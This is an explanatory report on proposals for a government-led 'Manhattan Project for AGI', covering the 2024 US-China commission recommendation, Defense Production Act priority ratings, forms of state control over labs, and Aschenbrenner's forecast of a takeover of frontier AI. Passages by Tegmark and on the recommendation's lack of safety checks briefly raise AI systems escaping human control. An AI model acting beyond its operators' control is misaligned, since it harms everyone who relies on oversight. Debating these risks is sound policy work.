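# Proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI and how the American right received them

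## What would a "Manhattan Project for AGI" mean?

"Manhattan Project for AGI" is the popular name for a project in which the United States government would lead or direct the building of artificial general intelligence, modelled on the wartime effort that produced the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme in November 2024. Officials have since compared the Genesis Mission, a narrower federal programme of AI for science, to the Manhattan Project. People use the phrase to mean different things, from large government contracts with existing companies to full public ownership.

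Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across all cognitive domains. The bar is high and also blurry, since specialists agree neither on a list of domains nor on a test, and they dispute how near the newest systems come. Superintelligence lies further on: AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. (Since September 2026 the US government has put "Super Intelligence", with capitals, into some official names, where it simply means AI.)

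A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Leading American labs include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021 and which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; and Elon Musk's xAI. Private money pays for nearly all of their work. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares on 18 November 2026 in the largest stock-market debut on record, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it planned to place another $26 billion privately with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Labs spend much of what they raise and earn on computing. Khaleej Times puts Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 at nearly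 $9 billion, more than half of its revenue for those months. The federal government buys from these companies and tests some of their models, but it does not own the companies.

### The wartime original

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the US Army Corps of Engineers, and Major General Leslie Groves directed it. President Roosevelt chose the Army over the Navy because the Army knew more about large-scale construction, which turned out to be most of the work. At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people.

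The Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion in the money of the time by the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. *The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), attributes some 80% of this to the plants that made fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that fuel the bomb. The share reaches about 90% only if one adds the raw materials and the heavy-water plants, which the Army built as a back-up for its reactor programme. Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico for which the project is best known, accounted for 4%. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

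Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost in today's money vary widely because they depend on the index used to adjust for inflation. Brookings puts the cost at $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Wellerstein, using an index of production-line labour costs, puts it at $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Adjusting by general price levels gives about $28 billion in 2025 dollars, which is less than Wellerstein's estimate despite thirteen more years of inflation. These figures give a sense of scale but don't support a precise comparison with an AI budget. By Brookings' figures, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks, so the bomb was not an unusually large expense at the time.

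The Army left most of the building and running of the plants to private contractors. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm, designed and built much of the Oak Ridge site in Tennessee, where Tennessee Eastman managed one uranium plant and Union Carbide another. DuPont built plutonium plants. Nobody knew which method of producing fissile material would succeed, so the government paid for several at once. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* lists three technologies for enriching uranium (raising the proportion of the fissile kind) at Oak Ridge alone. None was fast enough on its own, so in the spring of 1945 the engineers ran all three in series, with each plant's output feeding the next.

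Even the Manhattan Project's name was chosen with secrecy in mind. The Army first chose "Development of Substitute Materials", but Groves objected that it would attract attention, so the project was named after the location of its first headquarters. Soviet spies still infiltrated the project.

It also had a single deliverable, a bomb that an aircraft could drop, and one buyer, the government that had ordered it. Neither feature fits AI well. When the test device exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, everybody present could tell that it worked. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* doubts that AI will offer any such moment, even when models become able to improve themselves without human help. The article also cites an objection from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that people use his processors for video games, logistics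 and medical imaging but have no household use for an atomic bomb. AI labs also have many buyers besides the government. According to its share prospectus, Anthropic had 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year.

The difference that matters most for what a national project would involve is that an AI industry already exists. In 1942 the United States had no atomic industry to take over, so the Army commissioned one. Today, companies already have the researchers, the computers and the shareholders. A government that set out to build AGI would have to hire these companies, command them, buy them out or compete with them.

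### From customer to owner

Larkspur, a hypothetical frontier lab, belongs to its shareholders, decides for itself what to train and when to release it, and sells access to anyone who pays and accepts its terms. The table shows what six forms of state control would change, roughly in order of strength.

| Form of control | Who owns Larkspur | Who decides | Who may use its model |
|---|---|---|---|
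| Purchasing | Its shareholders | Larkspur, within the contracts it chooses to sign | Any paying customer, government agencies among them |
| Priority orders | Its shareholders | Larkspur decides what to build; the government decides whose order comes first | Agencies first, other customers with the capacity that remains |
| Security conditions | Its shareholders | Larkspur, but officials can delay or forbid a release | The users whom the rules admit |
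| Equity stake of 5% | Shareholders 95%, the government 5% | Larkspur's board, subject to any votes or vetoes that the government's shares carry | Any paying customer, unless the deal provides otherwise |
| Directed consortium | Its shareholders, though the government controls what the joint programme builds | A programme director who answers to the government | Agencies, and the public only if the director allows it |
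| Hard nationalization | The government | Officials | Whomever the government admits |

As a customer, the government can pressure a lab by threatening to take its money elsewhere, but a lab with enough other business can withstand this. Anthropic sold Claude to defence and intelligence agencies but ruled out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 was about whether a supplier may set any such limits.

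Under a priority order, Larkspur could not make the government wait. Such orders rest on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president put defence orders first and direct the supply of materials and services. The highest rating, DX, obliges a supplier to fill the order ahead of all others. A rating can also help a lab if it covers chips and electrical equipment for the lab's own data centre, because Larkspur would then move ahead of other buyers. In 1942 the builders of the atomic bomb wanted one of the top ratings but got AA-3, the third of four ordinary grades and no better than a TNT plant's. They were also promised an emergency rating for critical materials if they needed it.

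Security conditions govern who holds a trained model and who can use it. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Officials might therefore prescribe where Larkspur keeps the weights, which employees may handle them, what tests it must run before a release, and which customers may have the model. Larkspur's ownership would not change, but the company could be barred from selling a finished product, which is a greater loss of control than many owners impose.

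An equity stake can be a much milder measure, so the order of the table is only approximate. The federal government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. The 5% in the table is the stake that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly discussed offering to the government in July 2026, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. How much control a stake gives the government depends on the rights attached to it. A minority holding brings a share of the profits but, by itself, little control. A "golden share" carries a veto over specified decisions, however little of the company it represents. The Trump administration obtained one in US Steel, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

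The directed consortium comes closest to the wartime project. The government would set one goal, pay for the work, and have Larkspur and its rivals pool researchers and chips inside a guarded programme. The companies would continue to exist, as DuPont and Union Carbide did. They might keep their commercial products, but they would have less to sell after lending their best people to the government.

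Under hard nationalization, the state takes ownership of AI companies or moves their frontier work into a state body. Moving the work could leave Larkspur's shareholders with a company that had lost its best model and the staff who made it. Buying Anthropic alone outright, at its November 2026 valuation, would cost several dozen times as much as the whole Manhattan Project did, on any of the conversions above. The Cairo Review also lists disputes over intellectual property, competition law and the constitution as obstacles. The wartime effort did include one such acquisition, in Canada, where the government bought shares in the company that refined uranium ore at Port Hope, Ontario, until it held a controlling interest.

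Soft nationalization can cover anything short of hard nationalization in which the companies stay private but the state gains control or a share through contracts, orders, equity stakes or security rules. An agency buying subscriptions is not soft nationalization, but the term starts to fit when a contract's terms, or the lab's dependence on the contract, let officials direct what the lab does. Writers define the term differently. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, uses "soft" for equity stakes and wealth-sharing partnerships. The Cairo Review applies it to reporting rules, early government access to models and influence over their release, and so considers soft nationalization already under way in the United States. A reader could accept that description and still deny that any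 frontier lab had been softly nationalized in R Street's sense. More usefully, the Cairo Review suggests setting the word aside for a moment and asking who holds the model, who can access it and who makes the final decision on releasing it.

### Four groupings on the right

American conservatives answer those questions differently, and four groupings account for most of the disagreement.

National-security hawks judge AI policy mainly by how it affects rivalry with China. UnHerd (2025) placed Mike Waltz, then the national security adviser, in a White House faction that saw AI as the defining front in a new cold war. The tech right consists of technologists, investors and allied policy thinkers who want rapid AI progress and light regulation. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* names Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel among the group's leading figures. Free-market conservatives,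 including libertarians in this report, object in principle to state ownership and direction of industry. The populist right distrusts large technology companies and the federal establishment. Its best-known voices on AI include Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri.

Other observers divide the right differently. Nicastro (2026) counts three camps in *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Tim Estes, whose company makes AI tools for children's online safety, adds a "pro-family" side. He says it has allied itself with both the populists and the hawks, and that none of the three is aligned with the technologists. These divisions are harder to see because nearly everyone on the right wants to win "the AI race". Leicht argues in *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* that the phrase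 covers positions that require conflicting policies.

Individual politicians also cross factional lines. Nicastro puts two governors with establishment reputations, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah, in the same sceptical camp as the populist Hawley. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, attributes the failure of a proposed moratorium on state AI laws partly to disagreements among Republicans supposedly in the same group. President Trump is the hardest to place. His executive order of June 2026 rejected a licensing regime for frontier models, much as the tech right would want, but by the end of the year his administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to the libertarian Cato Institute.

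## What did the US-China commission recommend in 2024?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its proposal for an AGI programme on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won his second term. Allies of Trump had drafted an order that summer that included "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. The commission defined the goal for Congress, made two suggestions for reaching it, and specified little else.

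Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. Each of the four party leaders in the Senate and the House appoints three of its twelve members, for two-year terms. Robin Cleveland, who chaired it in 2024, recalled in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024) that the Republican senator Mitch McConnell appointed her in 2009. Members hold hearings, receive classified briefings and write an annual report. They cannot fund programmes, give orders to agencies or introduce bills. The policy analyst Dean Ball, writing that week in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, considered the commission well respected in Washington. But lawmakers often do not act on its recommendations, according to *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis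 & Rosenberg.

All twelve members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which followed six hearings with 59 witnesses and contains 32 recommendations. They marked ten as the most important and put AGI first. The vote covered a document of almost 800 pages, so we can't tell from it how strongly each member felt about any one item. The AGI proposal, which later divided the right, came from Michael Kuiken, a Democratic appointee and former national security adviser to the Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer. In an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), Kuiken described putting the idea to his fellow commissioners.

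### The goal and the money

The commissioners asked Congress to pay for a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (Some early accounts, including one by the government-technology site MeriTalk, have "usurp" in place of "surpass".)

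Those two descriptions set different standards. A system that did every kind of mental work as well as a competent professional would meet the first but not the second, which is close to superintelligence. The difference matters in a programme that Congress pays for, because the definition determines when the work is finished. An official using the first description could declare success years before one using the second.

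The recommendation's purpose also shifts, from acquiring a capability in its opening words to "U.S. AGI leadership" in a later clause. If OpenAI built AGI and sold it to anyone, the United States would lead in AGI, but the government might have acquired only the access that any customer could buy.

To reach the goal, the commissioners first wanted the executive branch to have "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies "and others". Congress normally grants money a year at a time, and an agency needs special authority to commit for longer. If Larkspur, the hypothetical lab from earlier, wanted to build a $10 billion data centre, a one-year federal order for $2 billion of computing would be unlikely to persuade a bank to lend the rest. A five-year commitment at the same rate might, because the bank could see where the repayments would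 come from. Even with that authority, Congress would still have to appropriate the funds. If a later Congress stopped doing so, the government would typically owe Larkspur a cancellation payment rather than the full price.

### How a DX rating works

The other suggestion was that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is a rating in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the rules the Commerce Department uses to apply the Defense Production Act's priority powers to industry. Most Pentagon orders carry a DO rating, which puts them ahead of ordinary commercial orders, which are unrated, when they compete for the same capacity. DX orders go ahead of both DO and unrated orders. The secretary of defense or the deputy secretary decides which programmes qualify for DX, and few do. In 2007 the Pentagon used the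 rating to speed up production of armoured trucks that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq.

A hypothetical American supplier can deliver 10,000 AI processors in June. It has promised 2,000 to an Army contractor with a DO rating and 8,000 to Larkspur, whose order has no rating. In April a company working on the national project places a DX order for 7,000, also for June. The supplier has to take the order because it normally sells these processors and the buyer accepts its usual price and terms. The project gets its 7,000, the Army contractor gets its 2,000, and Larkspur gets 1,000 and waits for the rest. If the DX order were for 9,000, the Army contractor would get 1,000 and Larkspur none. Larkspur could not recover damages from the supplier for the delay, because the act protects companies that miss a delivery to comply with it.

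The supplier must also place DX orders with its own suppliers for any extra parts it needs to fill the project's order, such as memory chips or circuit boards. Otherwise a shortage of those parts could delay the processors, even though the project had priority for them.

If Larkspur had won the government's contract, a rival lab or a hospital group would have had to wait instead. The rating therefore matters most for competition between companies.

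A priority rating changes the order in which buyers receive chips but does not increase the supply. Its reach is also limited. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's 2024 annual report, explains that Nvidia and AMD dominate the design of advanced chips, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company does almost all of the manufacturing. American priority orders can bind Nvidia, but they cannot compel a factory in Taiwan to start a production run sooner.

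The word "ecosystem" is a bigger problem, because the commissioners didn't say which goods it covers. Officials normally give the rating to a programme, and it then applies to the orders that the programme needs. The commissioners gave it to a whole class of goods. These surely include chips, and perhaps also cooling equipment, power transformers and the copper inside them. The more goods have the top rating, the less priority it gives each of them. American officials learned this in the Second World War, when they gave out so many high ratings that they had to create higher ones, and eventually allotted steel, copper and aluminium by quantity.

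This part of the recommendation required the least from Congress, since the defense secretary could already give a suitable programme a DX rating without a new law. The rating is also a limited power, because it only determines which orders a company must fill first. The Pentagon's 2026 threat to use the same law, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic concerned the terms on which a company sells.

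### A large purchase or a state project?

The commission did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters on the day of publication, in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but offered no specific investment strategies. The commission also did not say who would own the finished model, who could use it, or whether a company could keep selling it to the public.

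The recommendation includes no safety conditions. Payment would not depend on any test of whether a system does what its operators intend, and the plan has no step at which anyone could halt the work. The commission's technology chapter discusses AI safety as a matter of diplomacy, covering China's attendance at a summit in Britain in November 2023 and a closed meeting between American and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024.

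Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that the programme would have to work through "contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He pointed out that the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. He was right, but in wartime the government also owned the main plants and everything they produced, so DuPont had no plutonium business of its own when it stopped running Hanford.

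As worded, the recommendation describes a very large procurement programme with priority orders attached. It does not take any company from its shareholders or put officials in charge of a lab. But Congress could have chosen a version with more government control under the same wording. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's. If the government is to have the system itself, and not merely buy answers from it, the contracts must give officials the weights and the power to decide who else may hold them. The programme would then look much more like the directed consortium described earlier.

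### The evidence that China was racing

The case for urgency rested on China. Jacob Helberg made it more forcefully in public than any other commissioner. He was then a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to the military. "China is racing towards AGI", he told Martina and Tong, adding that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He also thought that limited energy supply was holding back the training of large models, and suggested that a partnership with industry could include faster permits for data centres.

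Helberg had set out a longer version of his argument in February 2024, when he co-chaired the hearing published as the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). He reasoned that China, with four times America's population, could have four times the economy and perhaps four times the military just by matching American technology and productivity. "So parity means the West is losing," he said. He called AI "a factory for intelligence" that could find a weakness in software, spot tanks in a satellite image or anticipate an adversary's response.

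This is a serious argument for staying ahead in technology generally, but it would apply equally to batteries or machine tools, and Helberg did not mention AGI in his opening statement. A country could accept the whole argument and spend the money on using existing AI in factories and the armed forces.

The hearing's three panels covered Chinese information technology in the United States, military uses of AI and quantum technology, and commercial progress. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cautioned in his written testimony, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), that China's military applications of AI were "still shrouded in secrecy". *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony from CSET, a Georgetown University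 research centre, covered investment, leading institutions and the state of Chinese regulation. Neither topic amounts to evidence of a Chinese programme to build AGI.

The technology chapter has far more detail, and most of it shows that China's government badly wants to lead in AI. In 2017, two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat China's best Go player, the State Council issued a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. Analysts estimate that state-led investment in semiconductors exceeded $150 billion over the decade to early 2024, and a further $47.5 billion fund followed that May. Ministries aimed to raise the country's total computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. The share of the most highly rated AI researchers working in China rose from under 3% in 2019 to 12% in 2022.

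Military purchasing provides some evidence for the same conclusion, though the numbers are small. Of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020, researchers found 119 that directly concerned AI. Unmanned vehicles were the largest group, at 38%. The commission warned that the data covered only unclassified purchases and predated ChatGPT.

The same chapter also gives considerable evidence that China was behind. The commission judged that the United States led in advanced chips, total computing power, cloud services and AI models, and that China on its own was unlikely to catch up at scale in high-end AI chips with existing technology. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in April 2024 that Chinese firms were at least two years behind their American peers. Other analysts thought that, by some measures, two Chinese models had roughly caught up with GPT-4 by June. The head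 of Baidu complained that China had too many language models and was wasting computing power on them. Chinese companies also had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model gave politically "safe" answers.

The commission asked Congress for a state-funded race to AGI, even though it counted among China's handicaps the inefficiencies "inherent in its state-directed innovation system." It also cited research finding that most of China's government investment funds fall short of their ambitions because of bureaucracy, poor management and unrealistic goals. The two positions are compatible if American contracts can avoid those failures, but the commission did not explain how they would.

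All this evidence is about AI, and the chapter's discussion of AI uses the term AGI in the recommendation but not in the findings on China. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this his main complaint in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the whole document, all in passages recommending that the United States pursue it. He also read the 2017 Chinese plan differently from the hawks. Its target of an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030 was only a little above market forecasts, which looked to him like ordinary industrial ambition rather than an attempt to build something that would upend the world economy. Helberg had not answered his request for comment.

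Lovely also pointed out technical mistakes. The commission referred to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI "a closed model" when it is a company. These errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI read the chapter closely, but they have little bearing on what Beijing intends. His comparison with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s is more useful. American politicians warned then that the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in long-range missiles, but new intelligence showed that it had four while the United States had dozens. The episode shows how much a country can spend on a claim that nobody has checked, though it doesn't show that Helberg was wrong.

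Lovely was right on the narrow question of what the commission proved. It is harder to settle whether China was in fact racing, because a government would not announce a secret AGI programme, and a 2017 plan is weak evidence about decisions made after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Others in Washington had been claiming for some time that China was racing. In September 2023 the China specialist William Hannas testified to a House subcommittee about China's progress towards AGI, in *Managing the dual challenges of Chinese technology appropriation* (Hannas, 2023). The commission could have tested that work in its report.

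It may have felt no need to, since many people in Washington already took the race for granted. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the idea through the Biden administration, which tried to slow China by restricting its supply of chips. The article credits a group of technology leaders, investors and foundations with shaping that policy.

### "A suicide race"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who heads the Future of Life Institute, objected to the goal itself. The day after the commission published its report, he called an AGI race "a suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024). His reasoning seems to be that if nobody knows how to control a system more capable than its makers, it hardly matters which country switches it on first. By this reasoning, better evidence that China was racing would be more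 alarming, but an American sprint would still be a mistake.

The closest Kuiken came to a reply was telling Axios that he preferred American to Chinese possession of AGI. He accepted that there were "definitely risks along the way" and said that people would have to confront them. This addresses the worry about which government will control AGI, but not Tegmark's doubt that any government would. Their disagreement depends on whether engineers can solve the problem of control while racing to build AGI, and the commission offered no view on that.

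In *Winning Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern described a problem that would remain even if AGI could be controlled. If the United States built it a year or two before anyone else, other countries would know that it was possible and could copy or steal much of the method. China would declare an emergency and start its own crash programme. Gwern asked what the United States would do with its year of supremacy, and the commission did not answer that question either. The first Manhattan Project gave the United States only a four-year lead before the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. An early lead in AGI would be worth most if it could be made permanent, but the commissioners did not explain how to do that or whether the United States should try.

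DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave the hawks a new argument in January 2025, when it released a model that came close to the best American ones at what appeared to be a much lower cost. Its founder had said publicly that he was aiming for AGI, so at least one capable Chinese lab had the goal that Helberg attributed to China. This was a private company's goal rather than a state programme, though the US had no state programme either. Randall Schriver, who had become the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the news had come at a helpful time, as the administration was considering tighter export controls.

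Kuiken argued more broadly that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any moment, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than anyone had thought. That May he repeated the point, according to The Washington Times (2025): "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." His case is more defensible than Helberg's because he does not claim to know what China is doing. But if weak Chinese results count as a sign that better ones are hidden, no evidence could ever count against the race. He also treats China's plans as fixed. If Chinese leaders were undecided in 2024, a public American programme to build AGI first would have given them a strong reason to start their own.

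### What Congress did

Congress has not created the programme. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, lawmakers were busy with the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. The law they passed that July did give the Department of Energy $150 million for AI, mainly to prepare scientific data and build AI models for research. Anthropic's computing bills for the first half of 2026 averaged more than that per week.

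The commission's second recommendation in the same report was more successful. It called for ending the exemption that let parcels worth less than $800 enter the country duty-free. Trump suspended the exemption for all countries by August 2025, and Congress included its repeal in the July law. It was clear what to repeal and the wording was ready to use, whereas the AGI proposal would have required lawmakers to decide the cost, the agency and the ownership themselves.

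The commission, too, moved on to other priorities. Its next annual report, in November 2025, contained 28 recommendations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tightening Export Controls Among Recommendations of Annual China Report*. The top recommendation, which had been about AGI a year earlier, was now to create a federal body that would bring together the offices responsible for export controls and sanctions, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

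A month later AGI did enter federal law, in a much smaller role. The annual defence authorization act of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the most advanced forms of AI, including AGI. The committee is to study where the technology is heading and how the military should adopt and govern it, but not build it.

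## Why do some people think a government takeover of frontier AI is inevitable?

In June 2024, five months before the commission asked Congress for an AGI programme, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start one regardless of what anyone recommended. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who became an AI investor, gave his reasons in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, his influential series of essays on the next decade of AI. Others have since reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Some think AI companies will make themselves so unpopular that politicians seize them, and others expect officials to tighten their control in small steps until it hardly matters who owns the labs.

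### Aschenbrenner's argument

His case for "The Project", as he calls it, comes down to five premises.

1. AGI is near. Aschenbrenner's summary of *Situational Awareness* calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He expected superintelligence by 2030, because AI systems would take over AI research and speed it up.
2. Superintelligence will decide wars. A lead of a few months could be enough, and the whole American arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
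3. Private labs cannot protect it. If China's intelligence service made stealing model weights its first priority, probably no company could keep it out without help from American agencies.
4. Washington will wake up to all this around 2026 or 2027.
5. No state leaves such a weapon in private hands.

He concluded that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028.

The argument doesn't depend on the premise about security. Even if nothing could be stolen from the labs, officials who accepted the other premises would still object to a chief executive commanding the most powerful weapon in the world. But Aschenbrenner thought the security problem was almost enough by itself to require a government project. He also expected it to help trigger one, once senators learned that Chinese spies were inside the labs. He thought a frightening demonstration could be another trigger,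 such as an AI system helping a novice make a biological weapon or hacking critical systems without human help.

He based his timeline on two precedents. At the start of March 2020, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full effort began only in December 1941. On this view, the government's lack of alarm in 2024 was poor evidence of what it would do a few years later.

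Aschenbrenner expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, the directed consortium described earlier. He did not expect soldiers to seize OpenAI, and he wrote that The Project might be "literal nationalization" but need not be. The Pentagon would deal with the venture much as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He pointed out that companies would still have a larger role than they have ever had in nuclear weapons, since they make parts for those weapons but may never hold a finished one. Once the danger had passed, he expected the companies to sell civilian versions, much as Boeing drew on its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

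Aschenbrenner called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that it was about what will happen, not what should. But most of the chapter is normative. He argued that only a government offers a sane chain of command, and that competing startups would be tempted to rush past safety problems. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* accurately says that he "both calls for and expects" a Manhattan Project. The prediction and the recommendation need separate evidence, because a person could be certain that a takeover will happen and still think it would be disastrous. Aschenbrenner himself was not confident that a government project would be competent.

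His prediction also supports his endorsement of the project. He reasoned that if the government is going to step in anyway, it should do so early, while there is time to secure the labs and build a functioning organisation. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to stop opposing the project and start planning it, so an influential writer who calls a takeover inevitable can make it more likely.

### Seizure as a punishment

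Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, has predicted nationalization for reasons that do not depend on superintelligence. He spoke in early March 2026 at a Washington conference held by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published the recording as *Palantir CEO Alex Karp on the Zero-Sum AI Race* (2026). Karp said AI companies were telling the public that they would take away white-collar jobs, most of which were held by educated Democrats. If the companies also turned against the military, he said, they would offend Republicans too. He called the result a "horseshoe effect", in which the only thing the left and right agree on is nationalizing the industry. He used a slur for anyone in Silicon Valley who did not expect this. Elon Musk replied "Good point", according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

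Karp had a commercial reason to say it. Gioino (2026) explains in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that Palantir's main AI product for defence customers runs on other companies' models, including Claude, and that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic threatened to take away one of the best. Karp therefore stood to benefit if the labs believed they would lose their independence by refusing the military. He may still be right, but his motive suggests reading the remark as a warning, since a lab can avoid a takeover by cooperating.

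In Aschenbrenner's argument, cooperating does not protect a lab from takeover, which becomes more certain as the lab's technology improves. Karp would therefore expect the government to take over a company that refuses to cooperate, while Aschenbrenner would expect it to take over the one in the lead.

Some evidence for the horseshoe appeared within months. In June 2026 the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, while Trump was talking about an ownership stake for the public. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Trump, asked about the overlap, said his voters' economic views and those of Sanders's supporters "aren't that far apart". In October the journalist Ackerman argued for nationalization from the left in *We Need to Nationalize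 the AI Companies* (2026), citing both jobs and weapons.

Both camps want a share of the profits, but that does not mean they agree on seizing the companies. They also have opposite complaints about weapons. Ackerman does not want oligarchs to hold a weapon of mass destruction, whereas the Pentagon's supporters were angry that a company had limited the use of one. Such a coalition might agree on the word "nationalize" and still fail to write a law, because its members would want the nationalized company to do different things.

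Sam Altman of OpenAI held nearly the opposite position to Karp's, in that he saw merit in a government project but did not expect one. On 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI signed a contract for classified work with the Pentagon, he took questions from the public on X. He wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem "super likely on current trajectory" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). Futurism reversed the meaning of this remark by presenting it as a prediction of nationalization in the long term.

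Altman did share the feeling behind Aschenbrenner's last premise. He said he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as if they were more powerful than the government, Kahn reports. In the same session, a developer asked Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, whether its contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, she replied "No" and added, "We control which models we deploy". If Aschenbrenner is right, no government will accept that answer for long.

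*AI wars*, an unsigned Hindustan Times column from July 2026, framed the argument as a problem for investors. It said the labs have bet billions on superintelligence and will lose the money if they are wrong, but if they are right, the results may be so powerful that Washington "will insist on monopolizing them". The column predicted that the industry would split, with the government regulating or absorbing work on the most capable systems while weaker and copied models spread through the ordinary economy.

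In late September, a second unsigned column, Hindustan Times' *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?*, argued that a takeover is also likely if the labs fail commercially. If they cannot earn enough from their research, perhaps because free Chinese models undercut them, the column said, investors will stop funding it, and "the national security state will likely engulf top-tier AI". Both mechanisms are plausible, but anyone who accepts both expects a takeover whether the labs succeed or fail, and it is hard to see what could prove that forecast wrong. Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests, at least, that investors had not yet lost interest.

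### Do the premises hold?

The date of AGI matters less to the forecast than its place at the top of the list suggests. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of his predictions up to 21 May 2026, found that most of the technical ones it examined had come true, had gained support or were on track. The September column was more doubtful about how far current systems can go. OpenAI's Astra model could draw a jet engine, but the columnist thought people would have to keep rescuing it if it tried to equip and staff the factory. Officials don't need to settle this dispute before they act, because a model that could break into power grids would frighten them even if it could not run a factory. So a sceptic about AGI might still expect a takeover, although the government might want to control only the most dangerous capabilities.

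Electricity is the best counterexample to the idea that military importance leads to state control. It spread quickly, it gave enormous advantages to countries that had it, and every tank and missile factory depends on it. By Aschenbrenner's reasoning, it should have led to a Manhattan Project. Instead, private companies in America did most of the developing and selling, and the armed forces became one customer among many. Steel, explosives and computing have similar histories.

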